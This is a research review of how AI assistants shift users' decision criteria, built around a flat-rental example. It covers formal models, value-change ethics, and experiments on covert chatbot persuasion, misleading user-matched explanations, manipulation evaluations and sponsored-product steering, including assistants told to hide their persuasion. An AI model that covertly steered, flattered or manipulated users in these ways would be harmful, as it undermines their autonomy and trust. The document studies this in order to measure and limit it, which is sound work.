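$$\alpha \times 1.0 - (1 - \alpha) \times 1.0 = 2\alpha - 1$$

Option A wins if the user's earlier self gets more than half the weight, so the answer depends entirely on how we divide the weight between the earlier and later selves. An assistant can interfere with that division. The later self holds its view of quiet only because of the conversation. If the user will live in the flat for five years and each year's self gets a vote, an assistant can decide the result by changing the user before they sign. We could deny a vote to selves produced by improper influence, but then we would need to know which influence was improper.

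### The problem in formal terms

Carroll and colleagues state the general problem mathematically. Designers usually train an AI system to maximise a single reward function, a formula that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues give the person a different reward function, $R_\theta$, for each "cognitive state" $\theta$ they might be in. The AI's action $a_t$ affects both the next situation $s_{t+1}$ and the person's next state:

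$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In the flat example, $\theta$ would include the user's weights. It also includes their beliefs and emotions, so the model covers belief changes as well as criterion shifts.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, which go wrong in different ways. Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Showing them scores −100 with the original Bob and 100 with the converted one. If the system counts Bob's reaction at each moment, converting him gives a higher total score than leaving him alone from the third step onwards. If only his final opinion counts, converting him scores higher immediately.

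| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change them early |
| Their final ones | Any influence that wins them over counts as good |
| Their initial ones | The system holds them to views they have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that |
| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | The AI may have to do almost nothing |
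| Those at the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
| One "correct" set | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| Every set they could come to hold | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all |

The last standard allows influence only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. If the user would have rented A on their own, steering them to B fails the standard, because B is worse than A by their old weights. Finding a third flat with A's commute and rent but less noise would pass. The standard is useful when the assistant can find such a flat, but it doesn't help when the user has to trade quiet against the commute.

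Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence on Bob can look desirable if the story is changed but the mathematics is kept the same. For instance, the videos might introduce him to astronomy, which he expects to find dull but comes to love. So the mathematics may not be enough to tell a good change from a bad one, and it seems reasonable to look at how the change came about.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

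The AI researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of forum posts. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how the values changed, not by what they became, much as a government's legitimacy depends on how it came to power. Her test is how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

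Ammann gives examples of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members appreciate it. Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender system shows them one video after another, and within weeks they are obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, although both end up with the same taste. Finley's case has features of both, since nobody coerced them but they never set out to change.

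Many criterion shifts in chat probably resemble Finley's. The user asked about flats, not their priorities, but could have changed the subject. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Ammann worries that a future assistant could do its job better by making its user's preferences simpler. For example, someone who always wants a burger and fries is easier to serve than someone who likes to try new dishes.

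Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change is also a wrong, because it takes away some of a person's freedom to determine their own life. She borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been mistaken about what is valuable, so they should protect their ability to change their minds. An assistant could weaken that ability without forbidding anything. Once someone writes a value down, as schools do with grades, people tend to notice what the written version covers and overlook the rest. An assistant that has recorded "cares most about quiet" may never show the user a lively street they would have grown to like.

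One reader of the series objected that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group, usually without planning to, and that this is mostly fine. This is a fair challenge to the test, because most people come to love things more as Finley did than as Daniel did. Another reader suggested that fully informed people might approve of a change they couldn't stop halfway, just as someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if they don't stop. Ammann granted that her criterion would rule out some good changes, but thought that giving it up risked much worse ones.

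A third reader denied that people's real values should change at all, and said that only their view of how to serve those values changes. This fits a user who wants quiet only to sleep. It fits Daniel less well, unless jazz turned out to provide something he had wanted all along.

A co-author of the recommender research described earlier replied that even a company with no profit motive would face this problem, because it would still have to specify which changes are legitimate. The co-author suggested judging a system by the values its users would have had without it, which would at least limit the harm.

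### What choices leave out

To apply Ammann's test, a judge needs to know about the process, which a record of choices may not reveal. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people they analysed each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons were repeated, and on average people changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the comparison was difficult.

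In a study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have tired, which would favor the earlier ones. The choices fit both explanations, and the researchers conclude that studies also need to ask people for their reasons. No assistant was trying to influence these participants, so anyone comparing a user's weights before and after a chat should allow for some change that would have happened anyway.

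A person may also appear to direct a change when they don't. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, converting and drifting. People opt when they face a life-changing decision and take it as their own. They convert when someone coerces them into a new outlook, and they drift when small steps commit them before they notice. Ji argues that AI can make converting and drifting look like opting. The user sees several options, picks one and feels no pressure, but the AI has already shaped which futures seem realistic.

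Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, promised him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet the agent. He prepared carefully for the meeting, which never took place. The guard acquired a false belief as well as a new ambition, so his case isn't a pure criterion shift. In a more ordinary case, such as a student who picks a degree because an assistant ranked it first, it is much harder to tell whether the person opted or drifted. Ji offers no measure for this. Ji also acknowledges that drifting can turn out well, so the student's later happiness wouldn't show which of the two happened.

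### Shaping preferences on purpose

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if influence is unavoidable, designers should try to manage it. They note that societies already shape preferences deliberately. Schools teach children to value fairness, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking.

Kanwal and Tran propose five constraints. A system should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their deeper values, and should leave them approving of the path they took. It should shift their preferences only within set limits. It shouldn't add to the factual errors behind those preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

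They measure approval by the preferences the person holds at the end, so that constraint alone would let a system manufacture its own approval. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this. At each moment $t$ it takes the distance $\Delta_t$ between the person's preferences and those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and adds up the distances:

$$J = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t$$

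This has the odd consequence that a lesson the user keeps uses up more of the allowance than a passing whim. Suppose the conversation about noise moves the user's weights by 0.4 in total, 0.2 off the commute and 0.2 onto quiet. If we measure weekly, a shift that fades after one week adds 0.4 to the sum, while one that lasts ten weeks adds 4. A different baseline would help in some cases, and Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational systems with a human tutor. They also concede that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction or violence. Their framework makes such decisions explicit but leaves them to designers.

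### Tests of endorsement

A judge who can't settle whose criteria should count can still check whether the user endorses the change in criteria, meaning that the user approves of it on reflection and knows how it came about. Several tests for endorsement exist, but a change can pass any of them for the wrong reasons.

The user may have consented to the influence in advance, for example by asking the assistant to challenge their priorities. People can also refuse influence in advance, as Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, does when she tells her assistant to ignore any future request for unhealthy food. When she later asks it to order some, her earlier instruction shows what she wanted then, but not whether she has since had good reason to change her mind. Advance consent also can't cover changes that nobody could foresee, as in Paul's examples. And a user could consent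 to each of a series of small changes but never have agreed to the overall result. One of Ammann's readers imagined a pill that earns you a million dollars and makes you 1% more like a mass murderer, with each pill making the next more tempting.

Another test is to tell the user what caused the change, including any commission, and ask whether they still want to weigh quiet so heavily. This should catch changes that survive only while the user is unaware of their cause, but it may miss deeper ones. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she wanted to. If she learned to want to, she would approve of the change, but her approval would come from the same upbringing. The test can also rule out a good change, since a user angry about the commission may reject quiet as a criterion even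 though they sleep badly.

A judge could instead ask the user again after a few weeks, which would filter out passing moods. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, conversations of up to ten minutes moved people's value priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points compared with a non-interactive control, and the shift had receded by the next task. But hidden persuasion can also cause lasting changes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried, without telling them, to shift their judgment of four acts, and a neutral chatbot discussed four others.

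| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chatbot | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The persuasive chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so some of the change could have been extreme ratings drifting back towards the middle, though Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. The researchers take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion, but they may have noticed and not minded. Either way, under a test of stability, the change this chatbot caused would count as the user's own, while the shift in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, where the assistant wasn't trying to persuade anyone, would not.

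Freedom to reverse the decision matters too. With a lease that requires only one month's notice, the user can move out if they find they still care about quiet, and a saved copy of their original priorities lets them see what has changed. Ji would also have institutions record the assumptions behind a recommendation and offer second chances when it fails. But the user will use their new criteria to decide whether to go back, so they may never see a reason to. Making the choice can itself entrench the change. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. Irreversible changes can also be good, as many parents would say of having children.

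The remaining test is to expose the user to the opposite emphasis, for example by having a second assistant dwell on the commute for as long as the first dwelt on noise. If the user still puts quiet first, one-sided emphasis probably doesn't explain the change. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't rely on the user's own account of why they changed. But they may stick with quiet out of stubbornness, or because they have already told their friends about flat B. Equal time can also mislead when noise matters more to this user.

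If the user goes back to preferring the commute, the reason may be only that they heard the second assistant last. A judge could repeat the test with similar users in the opposite order to see how much the order matters. Someone who changes their mind after every conversation probably has no settled view of how much quiet is worth, and in that case neither set of weights is more their own than the other.

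## Measuring the change in users

People's criteria drift even when nobody is trying to influence them, so researchers measuring an assistant's effect on users have to compare people who talked to it with similar people who didn't. Rahman and colleagues ran such a comparison in September 2026, and their experiment is a good model to start from.

### An experiment on value priorities

The 200 participants, all American adults, went through three rounds. In each, they read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to other people. One was the job offer in another city. In another, an 18-year-old had a sports scholarship, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling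 had signed a lease two hours away.

In the second round, the only one that involved AI, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. All three assistants had the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending an action, arguing for any value or settling the dilemma. The instructions didn't name any values. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, so the assistant couldn't simply agree with an opinion the participant had started with.

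The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words in the same chat window but couldn't reply. The researchers had made the text from the same three models' answers, and it only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire was a version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of people. Participants rate, from 1 to 6, how much each person is like them. Rahman and colleagues split it into three forms of 19 descriptions, one for each round, so that nobody would see the same description twice. Before the experiment, 100 other people completed all three forms, and their results were similar enough across the forms to make them interchangeable.

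Someone who rates every description 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates every description 3. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then calculated personal focus as

$$P = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{C + T}{2}$$

$O$ is openness to change, $E$ is self-enhancement (achievement and power), $C$ is conservation (such as security and tradition), and $T$ is self-transcendence (which includes care for others). The 4 and the 3 are the numbers of descriptions used to score $O$ and $E$. A positive $P$ means the person puts personal values ahead of social ones.

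The effect of an assistant is the change in its group minus the change in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})_{\text{assistant}} - (P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}}$$

This removes any change that comes from reading dilemmas, writing advice or answering the questionnaire, since both groups did all of that.

Personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the control group. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary, gives $d$ values of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. The differences between the three assistants were small enough to be due to chance.

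Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants' raw ratings of self-transcendence, before the researchers subtracted the averages, had hardly changed. So participants seem to have given more importance to their own success without caring much less about other people.

In the third round, participants gave advice on a new dilemma without any AI, and the other groups no longer differed from the control group (the differences were between −0.06 and 0.08 points). About a third of the gap closed because the control group kept drifting towards personal focus, by 0.11 points. The rest closed because the other groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27 points.

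Participants also rated the assistant on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's priorities moved, which was not statistically significant. A company that only asks users whether they like its assistant would probably not notice a shift in their priorities. But nobody asked the participants whether they thought their priorities had changed, so the result doesn't show that people can't tell when this happens.

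### What the experiment leaves open

Participants who talked to an assistant spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round, while the control group spent 9. The extra time may have mattered more than the assistant, because people who think about a career dilemma for longer might put more weight on success even without an assistant. The number of words a participant received from the assistant didn't predict the shift, which counts against the idea that exposure to AI text alone caused it. A control group that spent the same time writing down its own thoughts would be a better test of the assistant's effect.

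The conversations could also bring up new considerations, which the control text couldn't, so we can't tell whether the shift came from these or from the exchange itself.

The dilemmas belonged to other people. Someone deciding whether to move away from their own partner knows much more about the situation and has more to lose. They might hold their priorities more firmly, or they might talk to the assistant longer and be influenced more.

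The questionnaire measures general values. This has one advantage, because a new belief about the job offer has no obvious bearing on whether you resemble someone who values success. But it is also the main limitation for anyone interested in a particular decision, since a person can identify more with ambitious people and still give the partner's wishes the same weight in this one. The researchers didn't score which course of action participants recommended, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's advice.

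The third-round measurements came only minutes later and after a different dilemma. Participants might still have weighed the second dilemma differently if asked about it again.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two assistants of at least about 0.37 points, and comparisons with the control group were probably about as precise. The effect for Gemini was smaller than that. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The similar shifts with three assistants are reassuring, but all three were compared with the same control group, so an unusual set of 50 people in that group would have distorted all three comparisons.

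### Why donations did not change

In November 2026, another experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested whether advice changes what people do with money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

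| | Average donation |
|---|---|
| Advice from ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| Advice from a person | £28.30 |
| No advice | £30.40 |

None of these differences in behaviour was statistically significant, even though participants found ChatGPT far more convincing than the human advisers ($d$ = 0.91). In the experiment on values, people's priorities did change, but their ratings of the assistant didn't predict the change. Ratings of an assistant are therefore a poor measure of its influence.

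The results leave open whether ChatGPT had an effect. People who consulted it gave £4.60 less than people who had no advice, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about £10 less to £1 more. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which provided only weak evidence for no effect: the data were 2.4 times as likely if ChatGPT had no effect as under the alternative hypothesis.

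The two experiments are compatible because values are only one influence on a donation, so a moderate change in values should produce a smaller change in giving. If a conversation raised personal focus by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of personal focus lowered donations by 0.3 standard deviations, donations would fall by 0.12 standard deviations, or about £3. Detecting that reliably would take more than 1,100 people per group, and the donation experiment had about 140. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, but the true figure would have to be very large for the two experiments to contradict each other.

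The advice itself may also have made a difference, because an assistant that goes along with people's plans gives them little reason to change them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

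Also, participants who received advice had to state a provisional amount beforehand, and that amount strongly predicted what they finally gave. They may have been reluctant to move away from an amount they had already named. The group without advice named no provisional amount, so the researchers couldn't subtract one group's change from the other's, as Rahman and colleagues did.

### Explanations matched to a user's criteria

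An assistant can also leave a user's criteria unchanged and make its advice appear to follow from them. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested this with 167 people. Participants first made decisions without AI, which the researchers used to estimate each person's criteria. In each of 50 further decisions, participants made an initial choice, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation that highlighted certain criteria, and made a final choice.

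The AI's predictions were always genuine, but the researchers altered the explanations. If $e_{\text{AI}}$ describes the criteria behind the AI's prediction and $e_{\text{user}}$ describes the participant's own, the explanation was a mixture:

$$e = (1 - \alpha)\, e_{\text{AI}} + \alpha\, e_{\text{user}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the explanation was accurate, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gave the participant's own criteria as the AI's reasons. For example, someone who estimates people's incomes from their education might be told that the AI had relied on education when it had mostly used age.

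When $\alpha$ was 0.75 or more, people agreed with the AI more often when guessing whether someone earned over $50,000 and when predicting whether someone would want a second date. In the third task, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, agreement didn't change, but participants trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it. Yang and colleagues also found that matched explanations made participants more uniformly susceptible, so individual differences protected them less.

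Afterwards the researchers revealed what they had done. In the reoffending task, 71.8% of participants objected to adjusting explanations in this way, and 95.2% thought disclosure was necessary. People were more accepting in the dating task but still expected disclosure.

This method appeals to the criteria people already have, so it doesn't cause a criterion shift. A study that measured only weights would not detect the participants' false belief about why the AI gave its advice. Researchers should therefore also ask users why they think the assistant favoured an option, and compare their answers with what drove the recommendation.

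The design is also useful for studying criterion shifts. It keeps the AI's advice the same and changes only the highlighted criteria, so any difference in the results can be attributed to the highlighting. If researchers estimated participants' criteria again at the end, they could see whether the highlighting had changed those criteria.

### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

Much larger experiments have tested for manipulation directly. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues), a test of its Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The study covered public policy, investment and health. It measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and any changes in people's opinions and behaviour.

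The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to support a policy. In one condition it was instructed to use manipulative tactics. In another it was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

To measure the process, researchers used a language model to check the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the assistant was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. But the two conditions had similar effects on people's opinions about policy and their willingness to sign a petition, and both had more effect than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. The number of tactics is therefore a poor measure of how much influence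 a model has.

Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. They also recorded whether people would take an action, such as consulting an adviser or giving up part of their bonus to try a product.

A pure criterion shift could show up in these outcomes. In the health task, people chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. Suppose a participant scores the first supplement 8 for effectiveness and 4 for safety, and the second 5 and 8. With a weight of 0.6 on effectiveness and 0.4 on safety, the first wins 6.4 to 6.2. If the model keeps bringing up side effects until the participant swaps those weights, the second wins 6.8 to 5.6. The participant's answer on the scale would move toward the second supplement, and they might pay to try it.

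The researchers would then record a "belief change", although the participant's beliefs about both supplements haven't changed. Someone who had come to think the first supplement was more dangerous could give the same answers, so the test can detect a criterion shift but can't distinguish it from a change in belief.

The measure of opinion change would also miss some shifts. If a participant's opinion began on the opposite side from the model's goal, the researchers counted it as changed only if it crossed the midpoint of the scale. A participant who moved from 90 to 55, toward the model's goal, would not count, but one who already agreed with the model and moved from 60 to 65 would. The measure of process has a bigger gap because the eight tactics don't include disproportionate emphasis. A model that calmly spent most of the conversation on morning grogginess might use none of them.

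The investment task is different because it set the criterion by asking people to divide their money to make the most profit over five years. A participant who followed this instruction should change their answer only if their beliefs about the funds changed, though some may have let a new concern for safety affect their answers anyway.

Adding a few questions would make the test much more informative. Before and after the conversation, participants could estimate how well each supplement works and how likely its side effects are. They could also choose between pairs of supplements that the model had never discussed.

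### Three ways to measure weights

The simplest way to measure weights is to ask people how important each criterion is. But people may call a criterion important because it comes to mind easily or matters to them in general. Its weight also depends on how much the options differ on that criterion, so the question has to mention the range.

In a method called swing weighting, the user imagines a flat that is the worst on the list in every respect, and says which criterion they would improve first. The user gives that criterion 100 points and the others fewer, and the researcher scales the points to add up to 1. A user who gives 100 to the commute, 60 to quiet and 40 to rent has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

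A trade-off question asks the user to make two options equally good. Suppose one flat scores 9 for commute and 3 for quiet, and another scores 8 for quiet at the same rent. How low could the second flat's commute score go before the user stopped preferring it? If the answer is $x$, then

$$w_{\text{commute}}\,(9 - x) = w_{\text{quiet}}\,(8 - 3)$$

With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, $x$ is 6. If the weights change to 0.3 and 0.5, $x$ falls to about 0.7, so the user would now accept almost any commute to get the quieter flat.

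Conjoint analysis infers weights from choices or rankings. The user compares many invented flats, and the researcher looks for the weights that best fit the answers. A common model for choices between two flats is

$$\Pr(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k \sum_j w_j d_j}}$$

where $d_j$ is A's advantage on criterion $j$ and $k$ is how consistently the person chooses. The data reveal only the products $k w_j$. If a user is tired after a long chat and chooses more randomly, $k$ falls and every criterion seems to matter less. Researchers should therefore compare the ratios between weights, which don't depend on $k$.

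Scholz, Dorner and colleagues, in *A configuration-based recommender system for supporting e-commerce decisions*, compared these methods in a study of 153 people choosing a digital camera. Each person used one method and later ranked seven real cameras.

| | Average time | Correlation with the person's own ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 5.8 minutes | 0.49 |
| Trade-off questions | 8.7 minutes | 0.12 |
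| Conjoint analysis | 6.4 minutes | 0.25 |

The average weights differed a lot. Video resolution got 30% in the conjoint analysis but 13% with trade-off questions. Across the six features, the two methods' averages had a correlation of −0.68, so features with a high weight in one tended to have a low weight in the other. This is only limited evidence of an inverse relationship, because it is based on six pairs of averages from different groups of people.

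Trade-off questions may have done poorly because of the effort they required, since Scholz and colleagues asked for 15 comparisons when the minimum was five. The conjoint analysis used only 12 invented cameras, so a longer one might do better. Scholz and colleagues also tested their own method, which infers weights from the order in which shoppers choose features. It was the fastest method and about as accurate as swing weighting.

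Swing weighting looks like the best direct measure for a study of assistants. But users may repeat in their answers whatever the assistant has just told them is important, so the study should also measure their choices. It must use the same method before and after users talk to the assistant, because a difference between methods could look like a criterion shift.

### When stated priorities and choices disagree

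A user might tell a researcher that quiet now matters most but keep choosing flats with short commutes. In October 2026, Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this kind of mismatch in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using an older public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot responses. Before seeing any responses, people had said how important seven qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative, were to them.

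The researchers first measured each quality by a simple feature of the text, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. Participants who said a quality was important to them didn't reliably give higher ratings to text with the matching feature. The researchers then used other participants' opinions of how factual, safe or creative each chatbot was. On this measure, participants did give higher ratings to chatbots that were strong on the qualities they cared about.

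A user's choices can seem to contradict their words because a researcher measured the criterion poorly. If the researcher measures quiet in decibels but the user is concerned about barking dogs, the user will seem to care less about quiet than they say.

The survey did not ask people how much some features mattered to them, including response length, which had the strongest association with ratings of any feature. Concrete requests were more informative than general priorities here, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. In a study of flats, it may help to ask users what they would change about each flat, as well as how important quiet is to them.

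Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate each person's weights from their ratings. Most people had only about six conversations, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low was expected with so little data, even though people did differ in lasting ways. The reasons people gave for their choices were fairly consistent between the two halves, but they may still be inaccurate, because someone can consistently misdescribe how they choose.

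A handful of choices is not enough to show that one user's weights have changed. Averages over a group can still be informative, because random errors in the estimates tend to cancel out.

### A protocol for a user study

The experiments above suggest how a researcher could test, for example, whether an assistant makes people care more about quiet when they choose a flat.

#### Groups

Participants should be people who are actually looking for a flat. The researcher assigns them at random to four groups:

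- One talks to the assistant as the company released it.
- One talks to a version with instructions to dwell on noise.
- One talks to a version with instructions to dwell on commuting.
- One spends the same amount of time writing down its own thoughts about the choice, with a sheet of facts about the flats.

Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect emphasis can have, since both have a conversation of the same kind and length. Both versions should give the same facts about the flats. Comparing the first and fourth groups shows the effect of the real assistant, beyond that of thinking about the decision for longer. In ordinary conversations, users who care about noise ask about it, so a link between how much an assistant says about noise and how much a user cares about it doesn't show which caused which. Assigning the emphasis at random solves this problem.

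#### Measures

Before and after the conversation, each participant scores the flats on every criterion, assigns swing weights to the criteria and makes about a dozen choices between other pairs of flats. The second set of choices should use new flats, for the reasons given earlier. Comparing the two sets of scores shows whether participants' beliefs about the flats have changed. Participants should also estimate how often street noise would wake them, because someone may give quiet more weight after learning something about sleep.

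The researcher can then calculate how much of each person's change in preference comes from the scores and how much from the weights, and average the results by group. If the version that dwells on noise and the one that dwells on commuting produce different weights but similar scores and similar estimates about sleep, a criterion shift is the best explanation.

The questions themselves may affect people, as they did in the tent experiment. Because all groups answer the same questions, comparing the groups removes this effect, unless the questions also make people more or less open to the assistant. To check for that, the researcher can have some participants skip the first set of questions.

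#### Follow-up

Participants should repeat the measures after an hour and after two weeks. Both times they should consider the original flats as well as new ones, since a shift may last for one decision without carrying over to others. The researcher should also run the tests of endorsement at the follow-up and record whether participants have signed a lease by then.

Rahman and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment until the end and then let participants withdraw their data. With real flat-hunters, the researcher should explain the emphasis before anyone signs a lease, even if this spoils the later measurements. One solution is to run the two-week follow-up only with people who don't expect to sign for a month.

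#### Sample size

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a comparison of two groups, this requires

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That means 100 per group for an effect of $d = 0.4$ and 400 for $d = 0.2$. With four groups, the totals are 400 and 1,600. If a fifth of the participants are likely to drop out before the follow-up, the researcher should recruit 125 or 500 per group.

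Measuring people beforehand reduces the required sample size. If the first and second measurements have a correlation of $r$, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample size by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.7, about 51 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.4. A measure based on a few choices will have a much lower correlation, so it is safer to plan for the unadjusted sample size.

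An effect of $d = 0.2$ can change enough decisions to justify recruiting 1,600 people to look for it. Suppose users choose between flat A, which has the shorter commute, and flat B, which is quieter, by picking whichever does better on the criterion they weigh more. On average, they give the commute 0.2 more weight than quiet, and this difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 25% of them would choose B. A shift towards quiet of $d = 0.2$ raises this to 32%, and a shift of $d = 0.4$ raises it to 39%. If an assistant has millions of users, even the smaller shift would change which flat many of them rent.

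The researcher should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the weight on quiet immediately after the conversation, because a study that tests ten criteria at three times will probably find a significant effect by chance. If there is no significant effect, the report should give the confidence interval. With 100 people per group and no adjustment for earlier answers, a measured effect of zero is compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.28 standard deviations in either direction.

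## Checking whether emphasis serves a sponsor

Even if a user study shows that an assistant made people care more about quiet, it can't show why the assistant emphasized noise. If the assistant's company earns a commission on the quiet flat, anyone judging the case will want to know whether the assistant would have said the same without it. Several experiments show what happens when an assistant has something to sell, and they suggest a fairly simple test.

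### The sponsored-book experiments

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw to be "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

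One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Everyone else talked to an assistant running on one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some had an assistant that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The rest had one that was instructed to persuade them to pick a sponsored book. Within this last group, some people weren't told about the persuasion, some got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and some had an assistant that was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

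Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. Detection in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, counted as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
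| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, but persuasion made a very large one. The five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive assistant without a notice reported any bias, although those who did usually named the right books.

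The warning and labels lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with effects ranging from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so labels may help a little. More than half of the people who saw the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Next, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in all three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the neutral chat group and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group.

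Salvi and colleagues infer that the assistants had genuinely convinced people, because most of those who had kept their book still kept it after learning about the sponsorship. However, the share keeping the book fell 5 points from roughly 35%, so about one in seven of them changed their minds. Choosing between the book and a dollar is also a crude test of conviction. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and nobody had read the book yet.

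### How the assistants persuaded people

The researchers identified eleven tactics in the conversations, six that promoted a book and five that disparaged one. Three language models then labelled every book description, and a tactic counted only if all three agreed it was present. For each conversation, the researchers calculated how much more often the assistant used each tactic in the sponsor's favour.

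When it wasn't instructed to hide its aim, the assistant praised sponsored books extravagantly 96 percentage points more often than other books. It was also more likely to connect sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and to add caveats about other books (by 55 points). Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. It rarely made outright false claims.

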